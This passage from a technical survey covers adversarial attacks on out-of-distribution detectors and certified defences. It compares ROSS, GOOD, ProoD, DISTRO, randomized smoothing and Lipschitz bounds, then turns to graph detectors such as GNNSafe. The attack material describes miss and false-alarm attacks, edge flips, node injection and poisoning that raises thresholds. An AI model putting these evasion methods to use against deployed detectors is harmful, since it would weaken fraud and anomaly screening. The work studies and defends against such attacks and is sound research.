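The black-box results have a similar weakness. Stoica and colleagues report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255. But the ordinary white-box attack lowered GEN with ROSS from 84.7% to 54.3% at that budget, so harmful changes exist and the black-box attacks failed to find them. The black-box results therefore offer some reassurance only against an attacker who can query the system but has no copy of the network. An attacker with a copy is a realistic concern because ROSS is designed to work with public pretrained models.

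The ROSS paper describes the method as a first line of defence and acknowledges that stronger attacks may call for adversarially trained detectors. The evidence supports that modest use, since ROSS makes an undefended detector considerably harder to fool with an off-the-shelf attack, though it is known to reduce performance on clean inputs.

### Why published results are hard to compare

In their 2024 survey, Karunanayake and colleagues found that robust OOD detection had no equivalent of OpenOOD, the shared benchmark for standard detection, or the AutoAttack library for robust classification. Researchers used different attacks and criteria, so it was hard to tell which detector was best. Most evaluations relied on PGD with small perturbation budgets.

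ALOE's results vary widely with the set-up. With CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD and attacks on both at 8/255, its AUROC was 31.9% in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test but 16.1% in Mirzaei and Mathis's, which used a separately trained network and far more attack steps.

Lorenz and colleagues took a step towards a common standard by adding attacks to OpenOOD, but these attacks target the classifier's label. Their results show that a verdict can depend strongly on the attack, even when every attack changes the label. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked ImageNet images from unaltered ones with a ResNet-50. The one-step attack follows the gradient only once, and the patch attack can change the pixels in a single square of the image by any amount.

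| Detector | PGD | One-step attack | DeepFool | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |

Each of the four attacks changed the label of at least 93% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector would seem almost perfect at spotting tampering in a study that used only PGD, but useless in one that used only DeepFool.

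Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. The first uses strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them, so a one-step attack alone is not enough. The second adds larger datasets and other networks, the third considers how an attacker would respond to the defence, and the fourth uses adaptive attacks and altered outliers. They recommend the first level for every new detector and do not regard the fourth as the ultimate goal. That is reasonable for a detector meant for natural outliers, but anyone who claims that a detector resists attackers needs to test it at the fourth level.

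Even then, the perturbation budget may exclude realistic attacks. A false-alarm attack has to keep an ID image recognisable, but Karunanayake and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants an outlier accepted can change it freely.

### A checklist for robustness claims

These questions apply to any detector whose robustness rests on failed attacks:

1. Does the evaluation cover both directions? It should report attacks on ID inputs and on outliers separately. PRO's results on CIFAR-10 look respectable if a reader sees only the false-alarm attack.
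2. Does the attack target the score that the detector actually uses? This includes any input steps, blending, noise or bonus. An attack on the class label or on the base score alone is a useful addition, but cannot replace this test.
3. Is the adaptive attack at least as strong as the simpler ones? If not, it needs more work. The evaluation should keep the most damaging result for each input across all attacks.
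4. Is there a black-box attack as well? If it beats the white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading and the white-box figures are too optimistic.
5. Did the attack run for long enough? The number of steps should increase until the results stop getting worse. For a randomised detector, so should the number of noisy copies in each gradient estimate.
6. Are there results for several budgets? The worst case can only get worse as $\epsilon$ grows. If performance improves, or stays high when the attacker can change the image without limit, the attack is failing.
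7. Did the researchers fix the threshold on unaltered ID data before the attack, and do they report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at that threshold?
8. Does FPR95 appear beside AUROC, with clean results for both? Under a miss attack at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence with ROSS had an AUROC of 77.7%, yet it accepted 55.9% of the attacked outliers.

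## Proving that an image detector cannot be fooled within a budget

Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks by mathematically bounding the detector's score. Researchers compute these bounds by tracking ranges of values through the network, scoring many noisy copies of the input, or limiting how fast the score can change. Most of these guarantees cover only one attack direction.

### Interval bound propagation

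Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with the range it can take under the budget, then computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For a ReLU layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the bounds are

$$\overline z=\max\big(0,\;W^{+}\overline x+W^{-}\underline x+b\big),\qquad \underline z=\max\big(0,\;W^{+}\underline x+W^{-}\overline x+b\big)$$

where $\overline x$ and $\underline x$ are the upper and lower bounds on the layer's inputs, $W^{+}$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. The upper bound pairs each positive weight with the largest possible input and each negative weight with the smallest.

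Take an outlier with two pixels, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.3$, and a budget of $\epsilon=0.1$. The network has two neurons, $h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.5)$, and the logits of its two classes differ by $d=h_1-h_2$.

| Quantity | Original value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $h_1$ | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
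| $d$ | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The first class has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 0.60 for the original image and at most 0.71 after any permitted change. The second class can reach at most 0.52. A detector that flags every image with confidence below 0.75 will therefore catch this outlier whatever the attacker does within the budget.

The bound is loose. For $d$ to reach 0.9, $h_1$ would have to be 1.0, which requires $x_1=0.6$, and $h_2$ would have to be 0.1, which requires $x_1=0.4$. IBP does not account for this conflict because it treats the neurons as independent. The true maximum of $d$ is 0.7, which gives a confidence of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.70, the detector would be robust at this image, but IBP could not prove it. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so IBP works best on shallow networks whose training has kept the ranges narrow.

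### GOOD: bounding the confidence around an outlier

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, is the training method of Bitterwolf and colleagues. It uses IBP to find an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on the difference $f_k-f_l$ between every pair of logits. Since $p_k=1/\sum_l e^{-(f_k-f_l)}$, the highest confidence anywhere within the budget is at most

$$\overline{\mathrm{Conf}}(x)=\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

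where $u_{kk}=0$. If a network has ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed $1/(1+9e^{-1})=0.23$.

During training, GOOD minimises the usual classification loss on ID images and a loss based on the bounds $u_{kl}$ on auxiliary outliers. Early on, the bounds can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so GOOD uses a logarithm in the bound-based loss and increases $\epsilon$ gradually.

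The auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes even after filtering. Forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowers it on genuine ID images. GOOD therefore has a variant that applies the worst-case loss only to the outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify. In GOOD<sub>80</sub>, 80% of the outliers receive this loss, and the rest receive the same loss computed without an attack.

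To summarise the guarantees over a whole test set, Bitterwolf and colleagues use the guaranteed AUROC. It is the probability that a random unaltered ID image $x$ has a higher confidence than a random outlier $z$ could reach under any permitted change, according to the proof:

$$\mathrm{GAUROC}=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Conf}(x)>\overline{\mathrm{Conf}}(z)\big)$$

For example, two ID images might have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two outliers might have bounds of 0.3 and 0.7. The ID image's confidence exceeds the outlier's bound in three of the four pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 75%. A method without a useful bound has a guaranteed AUROC of 0%.

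The table gives results for GOOD<sub>100</sub>, which applies the worst-case loss to every outlier. None of the OOD test sets served as training outliers.

| ID set and budget | OOD set | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
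| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | LSUN classrooms | 90.1% | 75.2% | 61.5% | 61.0% |

The SVHN result is nearly perfect, meaning that hardly any photograph of an animal or vehicle can pass for a house number within this budget. For the handwritten letters, the worst case could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%, so we learn little from the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is tight, but the detector is mediocre even without an attack. GOOD<sub>80</sub> raises the clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 70.0% to 85.6% but lowers the guarantee from 54.2% to 42.3%.

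GOOD certifies only against misses. It places no limit on how far an attacker can lower the confidence of an ID image, so false alarms remain possible. GOOD has good accuracy because it doesn't constrain the network around ID images. A classifier trained with IBP to keep its labels on altered ID images reached only 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with about 90% for GOOD at a slightly larger budget.

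Testing a detector only with attacks can overestimate its robustness. GOOD's training, for example, makes the network very flat around outliers, sometimes so flat that the gradient is exactly zero and PGD cannot move. To avoid this problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to use several random starting points and images prepared on other models. IBP does not follow gradients, so its bound holds even where they are zero.

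### ProoD: separating the guarantee from the classifier

GOOD needs a wide, shallow network for the whole task, and it bounds every pair of logits, which becomes difficult with many classes. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) report in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that the same training settings produced classifiers with less than 25% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their method, ProoD, leaves the classifier unrestricted and adds a small network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is in-distribution and is the only part that needs a certificate.

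If $p_f(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, ProoD's final probability is

$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\big(1-q(x)\big)\frac1K$$

The second term expresses the assumption that an outlier carries no information about the classes, so each class gets $1/K$. An attacker may make the classifier completely certain, but $p_f(y\mid x)$ still cannot exceed 1. Therefore

$$p(y\mid x)\le q(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}=\frac{(K-1)\,q(x)+1}{K}$$

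The right-hand side grows with $q$, so an upper bound on $q$ over the whole budget gives an upper bound on the confidence. If IBP proves that $q$ stays at or below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most $(9\times0.2+1)/10=0.28$.

The discriminator has only five layers with weights, which keeps IBP's errors small. It trains on unaltered ID images and on the worst-case bound for outliers. The classifier then trains with outlier exposure while the discriminator stays fixed. Mixing in the uniform distribution does not change which class is most probable, so the discriminator cannot alter the predicted label.

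Training gives equal weight to ID images and worst-case outliers, so $q$ is low even for many ID images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's logit, which multiplies the odds of being ID by $e^{\Delta}$. This improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. With $\Delta=3$, the odds rise about twentyfold, so a certified $q$ of 0.05 becomes 0.51 and the confidence bound for ten classes rises from 0.15 to 0.56.

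The next table gives ProoD's results at $\epsilon=0.01$. The animal set contains full-size ImageNet photographs of nine types of animals.

| ID set | OOD set | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
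| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 97.3% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet animals | Aircraft | 97.3% | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

Ordinary outlier exposure had nearly the same accuracy and clean AUROC, but its AUROC under attack was below 1% in all five rows. ProoD thus adds a guarantee with almost no loss of normal performance. The guarantee is modest on small images, and with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, an attacker can reverse most of the ranking.

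The results from attacks and proofs differ by less than one point in every row, so a more precise proof technique could barely improve these figures. The weakness is in the discriminator, which on its own separates unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of only 62.9%. Its guaranteed AUROC is 57.1%.

A developer can also attach the discriminator to a classifier that is already trained. This lowered the guaranteed AUROC only from 46.1% to 44.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but from 57.5% to 50.1% on the animal photographs against flowers.

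ProoD also fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the activations entering it cannot be negative. As an input moves away in almost any direction, those activations grow, so $q$ falls towards zero and every class probability approaches $1/K$.

Like GOOD, ProoD certifies only against misses. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on ID images because robustness to them usually reduces accuracy. They also argue that a detector should flag some altered ID images because they are so atypical, though Chen and colleagues' definition would count this as a false alarm.

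### Smoothing a score with random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any detector because it needs only the detector's scores for noisy copies of the input, whereas interval bound propagation (IBP) needs access to the network's layers and usually special training. The smoothing guarantee covers changes up to a given $\ell_2$ length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

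Let $m(x)$ be the median score of copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value, and let $s_p(x)$ be the score below which a fraction $p$ of the copies fall. If $\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$, then

$$s_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\; m(x+\delta)\;\le\; s_{\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)}(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Detection as Regression* (2020) introduced this bound to certify the boxes that an object detector draws around objects.

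The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on $x$ and the other on $x+\delta$. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the first cloud scores at or below some value $t$. Moving the centre by at most $\epsilon$ can raise this fraction to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\epsilon/\sigma)$. The increase is largest when the low-scoring images all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards them. To bring the median down to $t$, the attacker must raise the fraction to one half, which requires $p\ge\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$. The same argument gives the upper bound.

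With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the two fractions are $\Phi(-1)=0.16$ and $\Phi(1)=0.84$. The attacked median therefore lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the clean image's noisy scores. Suppose a detector flags images whose median energy is above $-7$. No change of length 0.1 can then make it miss an outlier whose 16th percentile is $-6.2$, or cause a false alarm on an ID image whose 84th percentile is $-9$.

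In practice the percentiles are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate allows a small probability of error and uses more extreme scores to compensate. Stoica and colleagues normally use 25 copies for ROSS, which leaves a 1.3% chance that even the lowest score lies above the true 16th percentile. A certificate with an error probability of 0.1% would need at least 40 copies at this radius, and many more for a reasonably tight bound.

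The median also suits proofs about OOD scores better than the mean, because the standard bound for the mean requires a known minimum and maximum. Softmax confidence has both, but energy and Mahalanobis distance do not. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) tightens the analysis for the mean by also using the variance of the noisy outputs. *FS-IQA* (2025) applies the median bound to image-quality scores but adds the noise to the network's features. Its basic guarantee therefore covers changes to the features, and a guarantee for a pixel budget also requires a bound on how much pixel changes can alter the features.

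The main difficulty is that a small change to every pixel can have a large $\ell_2$ norm. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a norm of $\sqrt{3072}\times8/255=1.74$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the lower bound is then the $\Phi(-17.4)$ quantile of the scores, where $\Phi(-17.4)$ is about $10^{-67}$. No feasible number of copies can estimate that quantile, so the bound is useless. At 1/255, the norm is 0.22 and the bounds are roughly the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles, which a few thousand copies can estimate.

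More noise would help the proof but ruin the detector. Using the 16th and 84th percentiles at 8/255 would require a $\sigma$ of 1.74 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In the ROSS experiments, noise of only 0.25 already ruined the detector.

### DISTRO: adding a denoiser

A denoiser can recover some of the performance lost to noise. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* presents DISTRO, which adds noise to the image, removes it with a single step of a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. DISTRO also keeps ProoD's discriminator, which receives the original image. ProoD's bound still applies because it holds for any classifier.

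The table gives averages over several OOD sets with CIFAR-10 as ID and $\epsilon=0.01$ per pixel value.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 90.1% | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

The denoiser made the attacks much less effective but did not improve the guarantee, which depends only on the discriminator. Part of the gain under attack may come from a weaker attack, because the random noise disturbs the gradients. When the researchers retrained the methods on a common architecture, DISTRO's advantage over ProoD under attack shrank from 19 points to 7. As in ProoD, the certificate covers misses but not false alarms.

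The same paper proposes an $\ell_2$ certificate for any classifier. It averages the class probabilities over noisy copies and uses the fact that this average, $G$, cannot change faster than a fixed rate:

$$G_y(x+\delta)\le G_y(x)+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.12$, a change of length 0.05 can raise the confidence by at most 0.33, which is a valid limit on miss attacks.

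However, the paper uses a different length for each input. If an input's highest average probability $p$ exceeds one half, the paper certifies changes up to length $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. At that length the bound is $p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which exceeds 1 once $p$ is above about 0.66, so it no longer limits confidence. Inputs with $p\le1/2$ have no certified length, and the evaluation scores them 0.

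That choice undermines the "guaranteed" $\ell_2$ AUROC of 89.0% that the paper reports for DISTRO. An outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.45 is treated as if its confidence could never rise above 0, which the proof does not support. The calculation also favours the detector by using upper bounds for ID images instead of their actual confidences. The 89.0% therefore describes a ranking of certified scores and is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC.

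The comparison on a common architecture also contains an impossible entry, because a valid guaranteed AUROC cannot exceed the AUROC under an attack with the same budget. It lists a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% for ATOM at $\epsilon=0.01$ per pixel value, but an AUROC of 62.8% under attack.

### Certifying a classifier that can abstain

Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, treat "uncertain" as an additional class. The base classifier outputs "uncertain" whenever a measure such as the entropy of its probabilities exceeds a threshold. The method runs this classifier on many noisy copies of the input and selects the most frequent class. The share of outputs each class receives determines how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result.

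Let $p_A$ be the share of confident votes for the winning class, $p_B$ the share for the strongest rival class and $p_v$ the share of uncertain votes. The method gives two certified radii:

$$R_{\mathrm{CC}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\max(p_B,p_v)\big)\Big)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{NCL}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A+p_v)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The classifier keeps its label and its confidence within $R_{\mathrm{CC}}$, while within $R_{\mathrm{NCL}}$ it may become uncertain but cannot switch to a confident wrong label. With $\sigma=0.25$ and vote shares of 80%, 5% and 15% for $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_v$, $R_{\mathrm{CC}}$ is 0.23 and $R_{\mathrm{NCL}}$ is 0.41. A change of length 0.3 might therefore cause a false alarm on a stop sign, but could not make the classifier confidently label it "speed limit".

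For an ID image, $R_{\mathrm{CC}}$ is thus a certificate against false alarms, which GOOD and ProoD do not provide. Neither radius covers a miss attack on an outlier, because both start from an input that the classifier accepts. The voting theorem could cover that case. If "uncertain" wins the vote on an outlier, an attacker must change the image by at least the usual radius for the winning class to overturn the rejection. The theorem requires only vote shares, and versions for graphs use noise that adds or removes edges.

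The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which each guarantee holds. All three networks use noise of 0.25.

| Training | ℓ2 length | Label stays | Label and confidence stay | No confident wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.4 | 48.1% | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Noisy images | 0.8 | 21.7% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| Attacked noisy images | 0.4 | 60.2% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
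| Attacked noisy images | 0.8 | 38.2% | 37.9% | 38.2% |
| Confidence calibration and a denoiser | 0.4 | 47.8% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Confidence calibration and a denoiser | 0.8 | 23.7% | 14.0% | 24.4% |

For the first two networks, ruling out false alarms requires little beyond an ordinary certificate for the label. The third network's training lowers its confidence along the path from an image to the nearest adversarial example, which helps prevent confident wrong labels but makes false alarms easier to cause.

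The thresholds in this experiment were lenient, reducing accuracy on unaltered validation images by at most 1%. A stricter threshold would reject more outliers and shrink $R_{\mathrm{CC}}$. The method also takes a lot of computation, since most of the certificates required 100,000 noisy copies per image.

### Limiting how fast a score can change

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the length of the change to its input. If a detector's score has this property, then

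$$|S(x+\delta)-S(x)|\le L\epsilon\qquad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

An outlier that scores more than $L\epsilon$ above the threshold cannot be missed, and an ID input at least $L\epsilon$ below it cannot cause a false alarm. One evaluation of the network certifies either case, with no sampling error.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, explains why this rule rarely helps with an ordinary network. The easiest way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants. If each of ten layers can double a change in its input, the product is 1,024, and an outlier that scores 5 above the threshold has a certified radius of about 0.005, which is valid but too small to be useful in practice.

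Developers can instead build every layer so that it never enlarges a change to its input, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The energy score is then also 1-Lipschitz, because its gradient with respect to the logits is the negative of the class probability vector, whose length is at most 1. An outlier with an energy more than 0.3 above the threshold would still be detected after any change of length up to 0.3. But the constraint makes it harder for the network to separate its inputs, so training has to push the scores away from the threshold.

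This approach does not yet suit the transformers behind many recent detectors. Standard attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so no single constant limits how fast their output changes as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the same principle to detect tampering. Let $q(x)$ now be the margin, meaning the gap between the two largest logits. If a change of length at most $\epsilon$ gives an image a new label, the altered image $\hat x$ must satisfy

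$$q(\hat x)\le\sqrt2\,L\epsilon-q(x)\le\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$$

An attack within the budget $\epsilon$ that changes the predicted class can reach a margin of at most $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ in the new class. Rejecting every input with a margin at or below this bound therefore catches every such attack.

The drawback is that the detector also rejects unaltered images with small margins. On a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, it rejected 10.5% of clean images at $\epsilon=0.1$, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. The certificate does not cover false alarms or outliers, and an outlier with a large margin passes even without an attack.

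For ordinary pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues replace $L$ with an estimate from the neighbourhood of each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon=0.1$, the two versions of their detector caught every attack in the main test and rejected about 30% of clean images. Zhang and colleagues count 75% to 76% of the caught attacks as certified.

This certificate is much weaker. It requires the estimate to be at least as large as a value computed from both the altered image and its original. Researchers who altered the image can check this condition, but a deployed detector never sees the original. The percentage therefore describes particular attacks in an experiment, and an operator cannot use it to tell whether a new input is covered.

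### Certified budgets and attacked budgets

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that certified defences cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at the common budget of 8/255. An $\ell_2$ radius $r$ covers every change to a CIFAR-sized image that moves each pixel value by at most $r/\sqrt{3072}$. The table uses this conversion to put some of the budgets above on the same scale as 8/255. The row for median smoothing uses the worked example, and the other rows use published experiments.

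| Method | Certified budget | Covers a change to every pixel value of | Rules out misses | Rules out false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD on SVHN | 0.03 per pixel value | 7.7/255 | Yes | No |
| GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO on CIFAR-10 | 0.01 per pixel value | 2.6/255 | Yes | No |
| Median smoothing | ℓ2 length 0.1 | 0.5/255 | Yes | Yes |
| Voting with an "uncertain" class | ℓ2 length 0.4 | 1.8/255 | No | Yes |
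| Tamper detection with a known $L$ | ℓ2 length 0.3 | 1.4/255 | No | No |

For photographs like those in CIFAR-10, the objection is largely right. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, AROS kept an AUROC of 78.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, even when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked. ProoD guarantees an AUROC of 46.1% on the same datasets, at less than a third of that budget and with only the OOD images attacked. A developer who wants the best performance against known attacks would choose adversarial training.

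However, guarantees at 8/255 are possible for some tasks. GOOD's guarantee of 98.1% on SVHN holds at almost exactly that budget, and Meinke and colleagues report that ProoD's guarantees also extend to 8/255. How much an attacker can do depends on how much the ID data and outliers differ, and house numbers differ from animals far more than CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-100.

The comparison is also between a proven lower bound and an upper bound that a better attack may reduce. Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM and attacked it with several methods at $\epsilon=0.01$. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, its AUROC fell to 21.7%, below the 46.1% that ProoD guarantees. AROS may hold up better, but without a proof, nobody can rule out that a better attack would similarly lower its reported AUROC.

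Better mathematics can close some of the gap for smoothing. The standard radius is the largest that vote shares alone can justify, so certifying a larger one requires more information about the model. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the Lipschitz continuity of the network and more efficient confidence intervals to certify larger radii. The same strategy would do little for ProoD, whose proven performance is already close to its performance under attack.

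A more serious weakness than the budget is that the guarantees weaken or disappear once an operator has to choose a threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that neither ProoD nor any other method they tested could give a useful bound on FPR95 under attack. In the later DISTRO comparison, GOOD guaranteed an average FPR95 of 72.5% on CIFAR-10, but the bounds for ProoD and DISTRO were both 100%. A detector can have an FPR95 bound of 100% and still have a guaranteed AUROC of about 60%. If most ID images have a confidence of 0.99 and the outliers have proven limits of 0.9, most pairs of an ID image and an outlier are in the right order. But a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images may have to be as low as 0.6, and at that threshold the proof does not rule out a successful miss attack on any of those outliers.

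## How graph detectors can be attacked

Message passing lets an attacker change a node's OOD score through its edges, and several graph detectors add to this weakness by then averaging scores over neighbours. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a graph OOD detector's score, so the evidence comes from how these detectors compute their scores and from attacks on related systems, such as anomaly detectors and filters for suspicious edges.

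### What an attacker can change

The adjacency matrix $A$ records a graph's edges, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $A_{ij}=0$ if they do not. An attacker flips some of these entries, and the usual budget limits how many:

$$B_m(G)=\{G':\ G'\text{ differs from }G\text{ in at most }m\text{ edges}\}$$

The most damaging set of edge flips is hard to find. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible edges, so there are about $2.6\times10^{26}$ ways to flip five of them. Most attacks treat each entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ as a number between 0 and 1, compute a gradient as for an image, and use it to choose which edges to flip. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead an attacker. The gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to an entry, but a flip changes the entry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The gradient also scores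 each edge separately, although flipping two edges together can have the opposite effect to flipping either one alone.

A small attack budget for the whole graph can allow a large change around one node. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the Cora citation network with 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges. A budget of 5% of the edges would let an attacker change 253 of them. The average paper has about four edges, so the attacker could double the connections of about 60 papers. Some studies therefore add a local limit, such as not letting any node's number of edges grow by more than half.

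Attackers can also change features, and the budget then limits how many features change or how far each one moves. For continuous features, PGD works as it does for pixels. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing edges is often more realistic. A bank fraudster can create fake transactions (edges) more easily than alter a customer's recorded age (a feature). The paper's attacker can change only the edges that touch the target node. *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) considers a more powerful attacker, such as a botnet operator, who can coordinate the communication of many machines.

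In node injection, the attacker creates new nodes, such as fake accounts, and links them to existing ones. The original node features and edges stay unchanged. The budget limits the number of new nodes and usually the number of edges on each.

An attacker can affect a node's score by editing parts of the graph that are not next to it. After $L$ rounds of message passing and then $K$ rounds of averaging scores over neighbours, a node's final score depends on everything within $L+K$ steps. With two rounds of each, an edit four steps away can affect the score, although averaging usually dilutes distant changes.

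A budget for miss attacks makes sense only if an OOD node remains OOD after the edits. A fraudulent account is still fraudulent after it befriends honest users. But if a node is OOD because its connections are unusual, enough new edges can make those connections typical, and the detector may then be right to accept it. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for classification, where changing most of a node's neighbourhood may change its true label. They note that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define an unnoticeable change to a graph.

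### Test nodes and reference nodes in one graph

Developers train an image detector and set its threshold on images that are separate from the test images. With a graph detector, the test nodes are often in the same graph as the nodes used for training and for setting the threshold, so one edit to the graph can affect both.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model is trained on a clean version. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model is trained on the altered version. Poisoning can hide a target without changing its score, by raising the scores of the reference nodes and therefore the threshold.

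A defence can also look better than it is when training and test nodes share a graph. If the clean test nodes and their edges are available during training, a model can memorise them and ignore every later change. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that such a model is perfectly robust in an experiment but offers no protection to nodes that arrive later. They therefore remove the test nodes from the training graph.

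They also attacked conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of possible labels. The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if the test nodes and the held-out calibration nodes are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. They searched for edge changes that made the test nodes' scores differ from the calibration nodes' scores. The share of sets containing the true label fell quickly as more edge changes were allowed, but more slowly for an adversarially trained model. Conformal p-values for OOD detection rely on the same assumption, so edge changes can invalidate their false-alarm guarantee too.

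### How GNNSafe spreads energies

GNNSafe, the detector of Wu and colleagues, starts with the energy $S^{(0)}(v)$ of each node and repeats the update

$$S^{(k)}(v)=\alpha\,S^{(k-1)}(v)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}S^{(k-1)}(u)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the node's own score. After $K$ rounds, the detector flags the node if its score exceeds $\tau$. The reasoning is that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions, so a node's neighbours provide evidence about it.

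Wu and colleagues prove that the update lowers a node's energy if its neighbours have lower energy on average. On a clean graph, this can correct an ID node whose initial energy was too high. But an attacker can also use it to lower an OOD node's energy, by linking the node to others with low energy.

Suppose the detector does one round of averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=-4.9$. An OOD node has an energy of $-2$ and four neighbours with energies of $-3$. Its score is $0.5\times(-2)+0.5\times(-3)=-2.5$, so the detector flags it. The attacker then links the OOD node to ID nodes with energies of $-12$.

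| Added edges | Average energy of the neighbours | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | −2.50 | Flagged |
| 1 | −4.80 | −3.40 | Flagged |
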